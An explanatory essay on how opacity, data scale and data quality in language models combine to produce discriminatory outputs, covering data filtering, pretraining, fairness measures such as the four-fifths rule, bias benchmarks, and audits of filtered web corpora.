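# How model opacity, data scale and data quality combine to produce discriminatory outputs in language models

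## What opacity, scale and data quality mean, and what counts as a discriminatory output

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Developers train it on enormous collections of text, mostly web pages, and companies now use such models in chat assistants and search engines, and in more sensitive settings such as hiring and health care. Some outputs treat or depict people worse because of their race, gender, religion or membership of another group. Critics connect this to three hazards: opacity (the models and their training data are hard to inspect), scale (there is far more training text than anyone can read) and data quality (much of the text is poor, lopsided or unsuited to its use).

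The hazards can act in different ways. A fault in the training text can cause a biased output, while opacity mostly hides an existing bias or stops people from correcting it. Writers on the subject often don't distinguish between causing a bias, hiding it and preventing its correction, although a given piece of evidence is usually relevant to only one of these.

### From web crawl to product

Olmo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers, unlike most leading companies, publish their training data.

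Collecting training data starts with a crawl, in which software follows links across the web and saves the pages it reaches. Many developers begin from Common Crawl, a free archive maintained by a nonprofit. *SwaFlow* (2026), a study of how language models change over training, used the main text collection behind Olmo 3 and counted 6.35 trillion tokens (word pieces) in it, about 76% of them from Common Crawl. Someone reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need some 36,000 years to finish it. This first step therefore makes the data very large, and the data reflects both what people wrote on the web and what they left out.

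Next, a quality filter, which is an automatic rule or classifier, decides which documents stay in the training data. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for working out whether a model saw a given text in training, describes the filters used for the earlier Olmo 2. After simple rules and the removal of duplicates had reduced the set of web pages, a small classifier scored the rest, and only the top 10% stayed. For computer code, the filter kept projects with at least two "stars", which users of the code-sharing site GitHub give to show approval. Both filters rely on a stand-in for quality that may favour some writers over others, skewing the training data.

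Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, comes next. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a passage, and training adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside the model, to make the token that did come next more probable. In symbols, it lowers the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens). Suppose that in the training text, "the nurse said that" is followed by "she" nine times in ten and by "he" once. The average is lowest when the model gives "she" a probability of 90%. The model can therefore learn a stereotype from uneven word frequencies alone, even if no text states it. Pretraining produces billions of these parameters, none of them labelled, and this is where internal opacity starts.

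Developers may then train the model for a shorter stage on selected text, which for *Olmo 3* (2025) was 100 billion "high-quality" tokens. Next, in post-training, they use examples, ratings or rewards to make the model follow instructions and behave as they want. Post-training can suppress biased outputs, but it can also introduce new ones, because people choose the examples and decide what counts as a good answer. Navigli, Conia and Ross (2023), in *Biases in Large Language Models*, argue that even an unbiased model would acquire biases from the smaller datasets that developers use to adapt it. One of their examples is a translation dataset that leans heavily towards law and finance because it was built from European Parliament debates.

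Finally, a company builds the model into a product. It writes standing instructions, connects the model to documents or other models, and decides what happens to the output. If an employer's software has a model score résumés and then invites the top five applicants, the cut-off affects who is invited, but the model's developer may never have tested it. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) write in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that "fairness does not compose", meaning that a system can be unfair even when each of its components looks fair.

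### Opacity, scale and quality in more detail

*Data opacity* means that outsiders, and sometimes the developers, do not know what is in the training data. For example, anyone can download the parameters of Meta's Llama, but as Anthis and colleagues note, the company has published little about the training text. Even an open dataset can be incompletely documented. The published web text for Olmo 3 marks certain repeated passages for removal but comes without instructions for applying the marks. *SwaFlow* left the passages in, so its copy differs from the one used to train the Olmo models. The marked passages appear in 14.3% of the documents but make up only 1.63% of the text. Critics call the backlog of unrecorded facts about datasets "documentation debt".

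*Internal opacity* means that a model's computations do not show a person why it gave an output. Say a model rates one résumé 7 and a nearly identical one 6. An engineer with the parameters can repeat every calculation behind both ratings and still not know whether the applicant's name affected them.

*Deployment opacity* means that the people affected and outside researchers cannot see where or how a company uses a model, or what the results are. The Apple Card dispute of 2019 illustrates the problem, although it did not involve a language model. Some married women had received much lower credit limits than their husbands. The couples recognised the pattern only after comparing their cases online, whereas a rejected job applicant usually has nobody to compare with.

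"Scale" can refer to the text or to the model. *Data scale* is the amount of training text, in documents or tokens. It grew almost ninefold between two generations of Llama, from about 1.8 trillion tokens to 15.6 trillion, according to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026). *Model scale* is the number of parameters. The two tend to rise together, which makes it hard to tell which of them changed a model's behaviour. The Olmo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters were both pretrained on 4 trillion tokens, so comparing them nearly isolates model scale. The 32-billion-parameter version was pretrained on 6 trillion, which *OLMo-Detect* describes as one and a half passes over the same collection. Comparing the smallest model with the largest therefore changes both the number of parameters and the amount of repetition.

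*Data quality* here means how accurate, representative and fit for its use the data is. Developers often use the term more narrowly, to mean that the text improves benchmark scores. *Olmo 3* describes choosing "high-quality" tokens through repeated experiments aimed at raising particular capabilities. That is a reasonable way to build a capable model, but the chosen text can still be full of stereotypes, or contain almost nothing by or about some group.

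Four faults matter most for discrimination:

- Under-representation: a group or language supplies much less text than its share of the population. More than half of Wikipedia's editors gave English as their primary language, Navigli and colleagues report, although it is the mother tongue of about 5% of people; 87% of the editors were men. (Wikipedia's direct weight has since become tiny in some collections. It is 0.04% of the Olmo 3 text.)
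- Stereotyped or hateful content: a forum thread blames a town's burglaries on its immigrants, and the crawler saves it along with everything else.
- Skewed filtering: a word list meant to remove pornography also removes an advice page for gay teenagers.
- Misused data: developers apply data to a purpose it does not suit. A standard dataset for teaching software to tell word senses apart rests mostly on text from the 1960s, in which "mouse" never means a computer device. Outdated medical texts that adjust treatment by race are a more dangerous example, if a model draws on them for clinical advice.

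Removing the faults would not make a collection neutral, because someone still has to choose which documents to include. Navigli and colleagues expect that even a model trained on the whole web would show bias.

### What makes an output discriminatory

A discriminatory output treats or depicts people worse because of a group they belong to or appear to belong to. *Allocative harm* occurs when a group gets fewer jobs, loans, treatments or other goods. *Representational harm* occurs when an output stereotypes, demeans or leaves out a group. The same output can cause both. For example, if a model drafts reference letters that describe men as brilliant and women as pleasant, the letters stereotype women, and women may also lose jobs if an employer acts on them.

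A group can get worse results in two ways. In *unequal treatment*, which American lawyers call disparate treatment, the decision changes because of group membership or a sign of it. For example, the same résumé scores lower under a different name. *Adverse impact*, or disparate impact, is a markedly lower selection rate for one group, whatever the intent. A model that marks down every applicant with a gap in employment applies the same standard to everyone, but it will reject women at a higher rate if they are more likely than men to have taken time off to raise children.

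With older software, a company could try to prevent unequal treatment by deleting the column for gender or race. Goldman Sachs, which managed the Apple Card, defended itself by saying that it did not base decisions on gender. This approach, called "fairness through unawareness", is unlikely to work for language models. Ordinary writing is full of signs of group membership, and Anthis and colleagues cite research in which models readily guessed people's personal characteristics from their Reddit profiles. Removing these signs also damages the text. For example, a sentence saying that a woman's trip to South America was easy because she grew up in Portugal no longer makes sense if Portugal is removed.

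For adverse impact in hiring there is a well-known rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (2024), still carried in its regulations in 2024. If a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group, federal agencies will generally regard this as evidence of adverse impact. San José State University's *"4/5 Rule" Example* supposes that an employer selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 50 women:

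0.40 ÷ 0.60 = 0.67, which is less than 0.80.

The men's rate falls short, which is evidence of adverse impact against men but not proof. Under the EEOC guidelines, a smaller gap may count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if the numbers are small. If the employer had selected 4 of 10 men and 3 of 5 women, for example, the ratio would be the same but would mean very little. An employer can also justify a procedure by showing that it is a valid test for the job. The agencies look first at the whole selection process, so they may miss a language model that screens out one group early on if later steps even out the totals.

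The rule's legal standing is now uncertain. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which issues legal opinions for the US government, concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination. The Justice Department announced that employers need only show that a practice is reasonable, useful or serves a valid business purpose. The EEOC plans to rescind the guidelines and aims for the change to take effect in January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Private plaintiffs and state agencies can still use the disparate impact provisions in Title VII, and the four-fifths ratio can still be calculated whether or not the guidelines remain.

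### How researchers measure bias

A stereotype benchmark is a standard set of test items that measures how often a model prefers a stereotyped statement or answer to its opposite. "Prefers" means only that the model gives it a higher probability or picks it. In one item from StereoSet (2020), the model completes a sentence about how girls compare with boys. The options are "soft" (the stereotype), "determined" (its opposite) and "fish", which checks whether the model can handle language. The stereotype score is the percentage of items on which the model ranks the stereotyped option above its opposite, so 50% means no preference overall. CrowS-Pairs (2020) uses pairs of nearly identical sentences. One pair describes a discovery that nobody would expect from an astrophysicist, who is female in one sentence and male in the other. The test compares the probabilities of the words the two sentences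 share, and 50% again means no preference overall.

BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for QA, uses questions instead. A short story mentions a grandfather and grandson trying to book a ride, and the question is which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. In one version the story does not settle the matter and the right answer is "unknown"; in the other, an added sentence settles it. Where the story gives the answer, the score is

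2 × (stereotyped answers ÷ all answers other than "unknown") − 1,

which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no lean either way. For the unsettled version, researchers multiply the same quantity by the share of wrong answers, so a model that nearly always answers "unknown" ends up close to 0.

In a matched-case test, a researcher changes only a sign of group membership, such as a name or dialect, and compares the model's decisions. Such a test can detect *covert bias*, which appears only in indirect tests or decisions, whereas *overt bias* appears when someone asks the model about a group directly. To look for covert bias, a researcher might submit the same statement in standard American English and in African American English, the rule-governed variety of English used by many Black Americans, without mentioning race. Anthis and colleagues object that real people from different groups differ in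 more than their writing style, so changing the wording is a poor way to simulate a different person. This objection limits what a matched-case test can predict about real applicants. But if changing only the name changes the decision, then the name, or something the model associates with it, caused the difference.

An average can hide bias in both kinds of test. On a benchmark with 50 items on race and 50 on age, a model that picks the stereotype on 80% of the race items and 20% of the age items scores 50%, as would be expected from random choice. A model that favours women for nursing jobs and men for engineering jobs by equal margins shows no average gender gap, even though it sorts people by gender. Pooling hiring records across jobs or employers can hide adverse impact in much the same way.

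### When a difference is not a wrong, and when definitions of fairness conflict

Some differences in output between groups are appropriate. Advice on cancer screening, for example, should vary with sex. In other cases people disagree about the right target, such as whether pictures of a "CEO" should show men and women equally or in the proportions found among actual chief executives. In February 2024 Google's Gemini drew criticism for images that varied the race and gender of soldiers and politicians in historical settings where nearly all had been white men. Equal representation was the wrong target, at least for users who wanted historical accuracy, and outsiders had too little information to tell what had caused Gemini to produce the images.

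People who agree that a decision should be fair may still use measures of fairness that conflict. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and 60 in group A and 30 in group B are qualified. An employer with a perfect test could select exactly the qualified people, or select 45 from each group, taking qualified applicants first.

| Policy | Selection rate, A / B | Share of qualified applicants selected, A / B | Share of those selected who are qualified, A / B |
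|---|---|---|---|
| Select exactly the qualified | 60% / 30% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Select 45 from each group | 45% / 45% | 75% / 100% | 100% / 67% |

The first policy makes no mistakes but fails the four-fifths rule badly (0.30 ÷ 0.60 = 0.50). The second achieves equal selection rates, which researchers call *demographic parity*, by turning away 15 qualified people from group A. Which policy is fairer depends partly on why fewer people in group B are qualified and whether "qualified" is a fair label, neither of which can be determined from these numbers.

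Nor does the conflict go away if one gives up on equal selection rates. Let *p* be the share of a group that is qualified. Then

share of unqualified people selected = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × share of qualified people selected,

where precision is the share of selected people who are qualified. Now take an imperfect test with a precision of 80% in both groups, which selects 80% of the qualified people in both. With *p* at 0.6 and 0.3, it must select 30% of the unqualified people in group A and about 9% of those in group B. As long as the groups differ in *p* and the test makes some mistakes of this kind, no adjustment can equalise all three quantities.

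Anthis and colleagues go further and argue that even one such measure is unattainable for general-purpose language models, because there are too many combinations of populations, uses and group characteristics to check. Their argument counts against certifying a model as fair for every purpose, but it still allows testing one model at one task on particular groups, which they recommend.

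## The theory: why the three hazards should reinforce one another

The theory that opacity, scale and poor data make one another worse comes largely from three works published in 2021, the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. None of them tested the combination in an experiment. The theory rests on what researchers then knew about web text and smaller models, and it can be checked against later evidence.

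### The argument of 2021

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) argues that even a very large sample of the web does not represent everyone, because people drop out at every stage between writing something and having a model learn from it. People without good internet access write little of the web, so young people and people in rich countries are overrepresented. Some people who are online get driven away. The paper cites cases on Twitter in which people who received death threats had their accounts suspended while the accounts that sent the threats stayed up. Others, such as older people in the US and UK who discuss age discrimination, write on blogs, but a crawler is less likely to find a blog that few other sites link to.

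Developers then narrow the text further. OpenAI built GPT-2's training set from pages that Reddit users had linked to, at a time when 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. For GPT-3, a much larger model, it trained a classifier to keep the web pages that most resembled GPT-2's training set, Wikipedia and a collection of books, so Reddit users' choices helped determine which pages were kept. Another large collection, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, left out every page containing any of about 400 words, most of them sexual. The list included "twink", a slang word for a young gay man, so the filter removed pages that gay people had written for one another along with the pornography.

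Bender and colleagues conclude that the dominant viewpoint gains at each step, and that racist, misogynistic and ageist views make up a larger share of the English training text than of public opinion in the US and UK. The second conclusion is less secure than the first because their figures describe who uses certain websites, not which opinions the text contains. For example, a page that a young man links to on Reddit may have been written by someone of any age or gender.

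Their other main idea is *documentation debt*, which can leave a developer with a dataset that is "both undocumented and too large to document post hoc". This matters for discrimination because a developer who does not know what is in the data cannot trace a biased output to its source, and the people harmed by that output cannot hold anyone to account. The paper proposes budgeting for documentation at the start and collecting only as much text as the budget covers. The cost of documenting text, rather than its supply, would then limit the size of the dataset.

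Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) list 21 risks in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, beginning with discrimination, and give a more general reason to expect it. They point out that training rewards a model for mirroring language accurately, so a model can do very well in training and still repeat the prejudices in its text. They trace those prejudices to two sources that call for different remedies. Some text accurately records an unequal society. For example, old newspapers may mention mostly male surgeons because most surgeons were men. Other text gives an inaccurate picture because some communities wrote little of it. Collecting more text from those communities would help with the inaccuracy but would not change the accurate record of inequality.

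Weidinger and colleagues also explain why such faults are hard to notice. A slur is visible in a single output. But if a model writes fantasy stories in which the villain is never a woman, the pattern is visible only across many stories, and a user who reads two or three has no reason to complain.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), a report by more than a hundred researchers at Stanford University, covers what happens after training. Bommasani and colleagues coined the term "foundation model" for a model that a developer trains once on broad data and that others then adapt to many tasks. Reusing one model saves a great deal of work, but every adapted system may inherit the original's defects. They separate *intrinsic bias*, which is in the foundation model and harms nobody until someone uses the model, from *extrinsic harm*, which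 people experience in a particular product.

Opacity enters Bommasani and colleagues' argument in two ways. First, a foundation model's abilities emerge from training instead of being explicitly programmed, so its developer cannot list its flaws in advance. Second, someone harmed by a product can at best complain to the company that sells it, and they found no established route for the complaint to reach the developer of the underlying model. If twenty companies each receive one complaint about the same inherited defect, each may treat it as a quirk of its own product.

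### How word frequencies become outputs

The first link in the theory is the one in the earlier example of the nurse: pretraining rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its text. The size of the penalty shows which way training pushes. Suppose that 80% of the nurses in a collection are "she" and 20% are "he", and that nothing else in the sentence gives a clue. If the model assigns "she" a probability *q*, its average penalty during pretraining is

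−0.8 ln *q* − 0.2 ln(1 − *q*).

The average loss is lowest, at 0.50, when *q* is 80%. It rises to 0.69 when *q* is 50%, and to 0.93 when *q* is 99% and the model is nearly certain of "she". Pretraining therefore discourages a model from either evening out the imbalance in its data or exaggerating it.

Exaggeration can come in when software turns the probabilities into words. If it samples, meaning that it draws each word at random according to the model's probabilities, about 80% of the nurses will be "she". If it always picks the likeliest word, all of them will be. Many products fall in between because of a setting called temperature, *T*, which raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 0.5, 80% becomes

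0.8² ÷ (0.8² + 0.2²) = 94%.

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives a similar example with pictures. If a dataset of female health workers contains twice as many nurses as doctors, and the pictures do not show which is which, the most accurate classifier labels every woman a nurse. It is right two thirds of the time but labels none of the women a doctor. A classifier that labelled a random two thirds of the pictures "nurse" and the rest "doctor" would make more mistakes but preserve the proportions.

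Real models fit this picture only roughly. In *FinGPT* (2023), a Finnish model completed sentences by naming a person in a given occupation. The balance of male and female names broadly matched Finland's labour statistics. This would be expected if the text reflected the labour market, but the comparison did not involve the text itself. Always choosing the likeliest word does not reliably increase measured bias, either. *Societal Biases in Language Generation* (2021) compared methods for choosing words and found this one among the least biased on one family of measures and about the same as sampling on another. In *Who Gets Unmasked?*, Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) had an ordinary model, Qwen, write stories about people in 60 occupations. Switching from sampling to the likeliest word raised the share of female protagonists only from 78.6% to 81.7%. However, this overall share can hide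 changes within occupations, because always choosing the likeliest word produces the same story each time for a given prompt, with a protagonist of the same gender.

### How each hazard worsens the others

Developers can't sort billions of pages by hand, so they filter them automatically, and Bommasani and colleagues warn that the methods may be blunt or poorly documented. Any bias in how the filter measures quality then affects the whole collection. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of a billion crawled pages are in African American English, and that a classifier trained on encyclopedia-like prose keeps 2% of these and 10% of the rest. The share of African American English falls from 1% to about 0.2%. Crawling two billion pages instead would double the number of these pages that survive from 200,000 to 400,000, but their share would stay the same, so size alone doesn't offset the filter's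 bias. Audits of real collections are needed to measure how large such biases are in practice.

Scale also makes the text harder to check. Reading everything is hopeless (a billion documents at one a minute would take about 1,900 years), but a random sample is practical. If a share *p* of the documents has some fault, the chance that a sample of *n* documents contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ,

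and to make that chance 95%, *n* has to be about 3/*p*. For a fault in 0.007% of documents this comes to about 43,000, or roughly 90 eight-hour days for one reader. The size of the collection does not appear in the formula, so a bigger collection does not require a bigger sample as long as the fault stays equally common. Critics who say that a dataset is too large to read are right, but it does not follow that it is too large to examine.

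The reader would need far more documents to estimate how common the fault is than to find one example. An estimate within a tenth of the true frequency, with 95% confidence, would require about 5.5 million documents, which would take more than ten years to read day and night. Rare faults can still matter. In a collection of a billion documents, 0.007% is 70,000 documents, which could be most of what the collection contains about a small community.

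A computer can search the whole dataset, but only for things a person has thought of and can describe. Bender and colleagues make much the same objection to automated audits of models, because the auditor has to know in advance which groups to test. Many audits start from the categories in American law, which would miss caste, for example. The measuring tools can also be skewed. Perspective API, a widely used program that rates the toxicity of text, has given sentences higher toxicity ratings merely because they mention a marginalised group. Scale therefore produces a kind of data opacity that remains even when the dataset is published. Commercial secrecy adds to it, since outsiders cannot even draw a sample of the data.

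Faults that nobody finds stay in the data, and the next model may learn from the same text. Even after someone finds a fault, internal opacity makes the repair hard to confirm. An engineer who rebalances the text about nurses cannot look inside the new model to check that the old association has gone. The engineer must rely mainly on testing its outputs, and may miss the kind in which the association survives. Scale also makes each attempt at repair more expensive. Bender and colleagues doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain their biggest models often enough to keep up with changes in how people talk about race or sexual harassment. They use the term "value-lock" for the result, in which the model keeps using the older, less inclusive language.

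Reuse then repeats a model's errors at every organisation that relies on it. If ten employers each have a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting an applicant and decide independently, the chance that all ten reject that applicant is about one in ten million. If all ten use the same model and it makes the same error each time, the chance is 20%. The average employer makes no more mistakes than before, but all ten now wrongly reject the same one in five applicants. This becomes group discrimination if the shared error falls mainly on one group. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) offers some support for the general idea, since sharing training data appeared to make outcomes more uniform across systems in its experiments.

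Finally, people publish what models write, and crawlers collect it. Bender and colleagues feared that stereotypes would return to the training text in this way and grow with each generation of models. Taori and Hashimoto worked out when that growth stops. Let *m* be the number of new examples that people produce in each round, *k* the number that the current model produces, and *δ* the most by which a newly trained model's bias differs from the bias in its training data. Then, however many rounds there are, the total drift is at most

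((*m* + *k*) ÷ *m*) × *δ*.

If a model exaggerates a bias by two percentage points and people write half of the new text, the drift cannot exceed four points. If people write only a tenth of it, the limit is 20 points. A model that samples faithfully has a small *δ*, so it remains fairly stable. In the paper's experiments on generated text, toxicity grew much less with sampling than with a method that searches for the most likely sequence. The formula assumes that people go on writing as they did before. If they start to imitate the models, their writing no longer counteracts the drift, and the limit does not hold.

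### Causing a bias, hiding it and failing to correct it

These links are of different kinds, and treating them all as causes makes the theory look stronger than it is. If a company published all its training data and a perfect explanation of its model tomorrow, the model would still give the same outputs. Opacity did not create the bias in them, though it may have kept people from noticing or proving it. *Too old, too foreign, too replaceable?*, a study of ageing immigrants and AI at work, quotes a compliance officer in finance who said the software "gave the old bias a new, modern-looking reason". The remark describes software hiding a bias that already existed, not causing it. Only six of the participants described this pattern, and they were reporting how the systems seemed to them.

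Over a longer period, opacity can contribute to bias indirectly by hindering correction. A fault that stays hidden passes into the next model, which might have been free of it if someone had looked. Researchers can only test this by following models over time.

Correction can also fail when nothing is hidden. Weidinger and colleagues describe a tool for ranking job applicants that Amazon built before the current generation of language models. It marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". Amazon had the data and the code, and its staff found the problem and corrected for that word. The tool still favoured men, because it had learned from Amazon's past hiring and there were too few records of successful women to retrain it on. Amazon gave up the project. More transparency would not have helped, because the obstacle was poor data.

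More data could make a model better at serving a minority but no less likely to treat the majority as the default, which also complicates the case against scale. In the invented filtering example, doubling the crawl left the share of African American English unchanged but added 200,000 pages of it. The share probably matters most when a prompt gives no hint about whom it concerns, since the model then falls back on whatever is most common. The number of pages matters more for whether the model can process the dialect at all. The evidence on languages that Bender and colleagues cite is mixed. A model trained on 104 languages at once did better on several tasks in four languages with little text than models trained on a comparable amount of text in each language alone. But models that developers had designed for one language, or given extra text in it, generally beat the multilingual model.

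A different objection is that the theory puts too much weight on data. Hooker (2021), in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"*, argues against the common belief that a model merely reflects its dataset. One design choice she considers is the length of training. A model tends to learn common patterns before rare ones, so stopping early can reduce accuracy more for an under-represented group than for everyone else. Another design choice is differential privacy, which protects the people in the data by limiting how much a model can learn from any one example and adding random noise. Patterns that appear in only a few examples are the easiest to lose in the noise. In both cases the data and the design act together, since the group is rare in the text and the developer's choice determines how much that rarity reduces the model's accuracy for the group.

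The clearest recent example involves no change to the data. Che and colleagues studied diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps instead of writing from left to right. One of these models, LLaDA, gave a 66% probability that the manager in a story was a woman, but with its default settings only 21% of its stories about managers had a female manager. At each step the software proposes a word for every blank, keeps the words with the highest probabilities and tries again with the rest. This favours whichever gender is more likely for the occupation. It also fills in the surrounding text first, which tended to tip the story towards a man when the model gave men and women similar probabilities for the occupation. Changing one line of code, so that the choice of which blank to fill no longer depended on the word proposed for it, reduced the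 exaggeration of the more likely gender but left the tilt towards men.

Biased data can even produce the opposite bias. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) analyses a hypothetical employer whose managers discriminate against Black applicants and so hire only the exceptionally good ones. Black employees therefore perform unusually well in the company's records, and an algorithm trained on those records to predict job performance will recommend more Black applicants than it would have if the managers had been fair. An algorithm trained to imitate the managers' decisions would instead copy their prejudice. Pretraining is closer to imitation, since a language model learns to predict what people wrote, but a company that later trains the model on some measure of success could run into either effect.

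Hooker does not deny that better data would help, but she notes that repairing it requires knowing beforehand which features cause the harm and having complete labels for group membership and every proxy for it. Scale and opacity make this knowledge and these labels hard to get. For example, nobody has labelled several trillion words of text by the race of their writers, and few of those writers could be asked. This difficulty supports the theory's claim about correction, even if model design causes much of the bias.

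Post-training is the largest gap in the 2021 argument, because frequency matching describes a model that has only been pretrained. A stereotype that is common in the training text may rarely appear in a finished assistant's answers. We can't tell from the theory whether the stereotype is gone or just no longer shows up when someone asks about it directly, and the question remains open.

### Predictions that the evidence can check

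The theory makes a series of separate predictions, and some of them could fail without bringing down the rest.

1. Automatic filters should discard text by or about some groups at a higher rate than other text. If audits found equal rates, scale might still make data hard to read, but it would not skew the data in this way.
2. A model's outputs should follow the frequencies in its training text, and should exaggerate them when the software favours likely words. Tracing studies such as *How far can bias go?* (2024) look for this by following a bias from the text to the outputs.
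3. When a developer changes the text and keeps everything else the same, the bias should change too. Any bias that remains must have come from text that the developer left alone, or from the design or post-training.
4. Larger models and datasets should not become fair merely by being large. This is the modest version of the claim about scale, and the finding in *Scaling Language Models* (2021) that gender bias had no consistent relation to model size is compatible with it. The same finding counts against the bolder version, in which bias grows with size.
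5. Systems that share a model or training data should make the same mistakes about the same people more often than unrelated systems do.
6. If opacity hides bias, matched-case tests should find unequal decisions by models that give unobjectionable answers to direct questions, and the reasons that the models offer should not mention the group.
7. Outsiders should find and report faults sooner in open models, and developers should then fix them sooner. Nothing in the theory implies that an open model is less biased on the day of its release.
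8. Poor text should do more damage in a large, opaque system than in a small, open one trained on equally poor text. This is what "reinforce" means, taken literally, and it is the hardest prediction to test, because someone would have to vary size, openness and data quality independently and then wait to see which faults people found and fixed.

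## Audits of training text: what is in it and what filters remove

Researchers can check the theory's first prediction, about uneven filtering, without training a model. They run a filter over a published text collection or a sample of raw web pages and count what it removes and what it keeps. Such an audit shows what a model could learn from the text, but it does not establish how a trained model behaves, because the model may learn little from a rare kind of page and post-training may suppress what it did learn.

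### How quality filters work

The simplest filter removes every page that contains a word on a list, whatever the page is about. Rule-based filters are nearly as simple. DeepMind's rules for its Gopher model, for example, drop pages that are very short or repetitive, contain too many symbols, or lack common words such as "the" and "with".

A reference classifier instead compares each page with text that the developer already considers good. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the one that OpenAI had described for GPT-3. They trained it to tell 240 million words of Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit apart from 240 million words of ordinary web text. The classifier gives every word and short phrase a weight, adds up the weights for a page to get a total *s*, and converts the total into a probability:

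P(high quality) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ).

Suppose "the senator" is more common in the reference text than on the rest of the web, and "my mom" is less common. Then "the senator" raises a page's score and "my mom" lowers it. The score measures how closely a page resembles the reference text, without anyone defining quality.

Many newer collections use an educational classifier to select pages. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) explains that a large language model first rates a sample of pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. A much smaller model then learns to imitate those ratings, because running the large one on billions of pages would cost too much. Developers typically keep pages that score at least 3. FineWeb-Edu, a popular open collection, was built this way.

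Developers also use toxicity classifiers, which learn from examples of abusive text, and language identifiers, which drop pages that do not appear to be in the intended language.

### What a word list removes along with the abuse

The best-known early audit concerns the word list used to filter the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4. The list was originally made to keep rude suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) recreated C4 without the list and examined the pages it had removed. They sorted 100,000 of these pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics.

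The list was more likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation than pages that mentioned race or ethnicity. When Dodge and colleagues read a small sample of the removed pages, they found nothing offensive or sexual in 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay". Several of these were about marriage or dating. Most of the pages with these words did contain the kind of content the list was meant to remove, but its errors disproportionately affected pages that mentioned sexual orientation.

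The dialect analysis used a classifier that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets, matched by location to census data on race and ethnicity. It estimates how likely a text is to be in African American English, Hispanic-aligned English, White-aligned English or a fourth, mixed category. The word list removed 42% of the documents that the classifier labelled African American English and 32% of those it labelled Hispanic-aligned, but only 6.2% of the White-aligned ones.

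A filter for toxic text can also remove text by the people the abuse targets, because they use many of the same words as their abusers. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 pages mention a small group. A hundred are abusive and contain a slur. Another 150 contain the same slur but were written by members of the group who were reporting abuse, arguing about the word or using it among friends. A word list would remove all 250 pages, a quarter of the text about the group, though most of them are not abusive. A group that is rarely insulted would lose very little. Pages that demean the first group in polite language would remain. A word list also has no information about the speaker, yet Dodge and colleagues note that who uses a word affects how offensive it is: a reclaimed slur is less offensive from a Black speaker than from a white one.

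A toxicity classifier can make the same mistake less visibly. If a group's name appears mostly in abusive training examples, the classifier treats the name itself as a sign of abuse. Even a perfect filter would leave fewer pages that mention a group that is often abused, but this would be easier to defend because the group's own writing would remain.

The share of mentions removed varies by filter and by group. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters over web text that named people with entries in Wikidata, a public database. The C4 word list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. Among Western women, the occupation with the most removals was "pornographic actor". The three toxicity classifiers each removed less than 1% of the mentions of any group.

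These losses are small compared with the imbalance already in the text. Based on the same figures, women account for about 21.5% of all the mentions before filtering and 21.2% after the word list is applied. Wikidata itself covers more men than women, which explains some of the starting gap. What people publish therefore seems to affect the gender balance much more than this filter does, though the filter has a much larger effect on dialect.

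### Whose writing resembles the reference text

Reference classifiers remove far more text than word lists do, and their decisions cannot be traced to any single word. Gururangan and colleagues tested their copy of the GPT-3 filter on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. School newspapers suit this test because they are all one kind of writing and each comes from a known place.

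The filter gave higher average scores to newspapers from larger schools and from wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas. Each effect was modest. Doubling local home values went with a rise of one percentage point, for instance, when the other factors stayed the same. The effects add up, however. Take a school in a fully urban county where 60% of adults have degrees and the median home costs $800,000, and compare it with an equally large one in a fully rural county where the figures are 20% and $200,000. The published coefficients imply a gap of about 11 points:

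6.9 (urban location) + 2.4 (education) + 2.0 (home values) = 11.3.

These factors and the others in the model, such as school size, explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Subject matter had larger effects. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food, and pieces that used "I" or "you" scored five points lower. The comparison between schools did not adjust for subject, so students in wealthier areas may have scored higher partly because they wrote more about politics. Either way, the filter would keep fewer articles from poorer and rural areas.

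The filter gave reliable and unreliable news outlets similar scores, so this cannot be justified as selection for accuracy. Pages that resemble good text can also still be harmful. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's tests, a classifier that used Reddit-linked pages as its reference kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those that other filters had flagged as toxic, so flagged sentences made up a larger share of the filtered text than of the raw text. The same classifier removed more mentions of men than of women, while the word list had the opposite effect.

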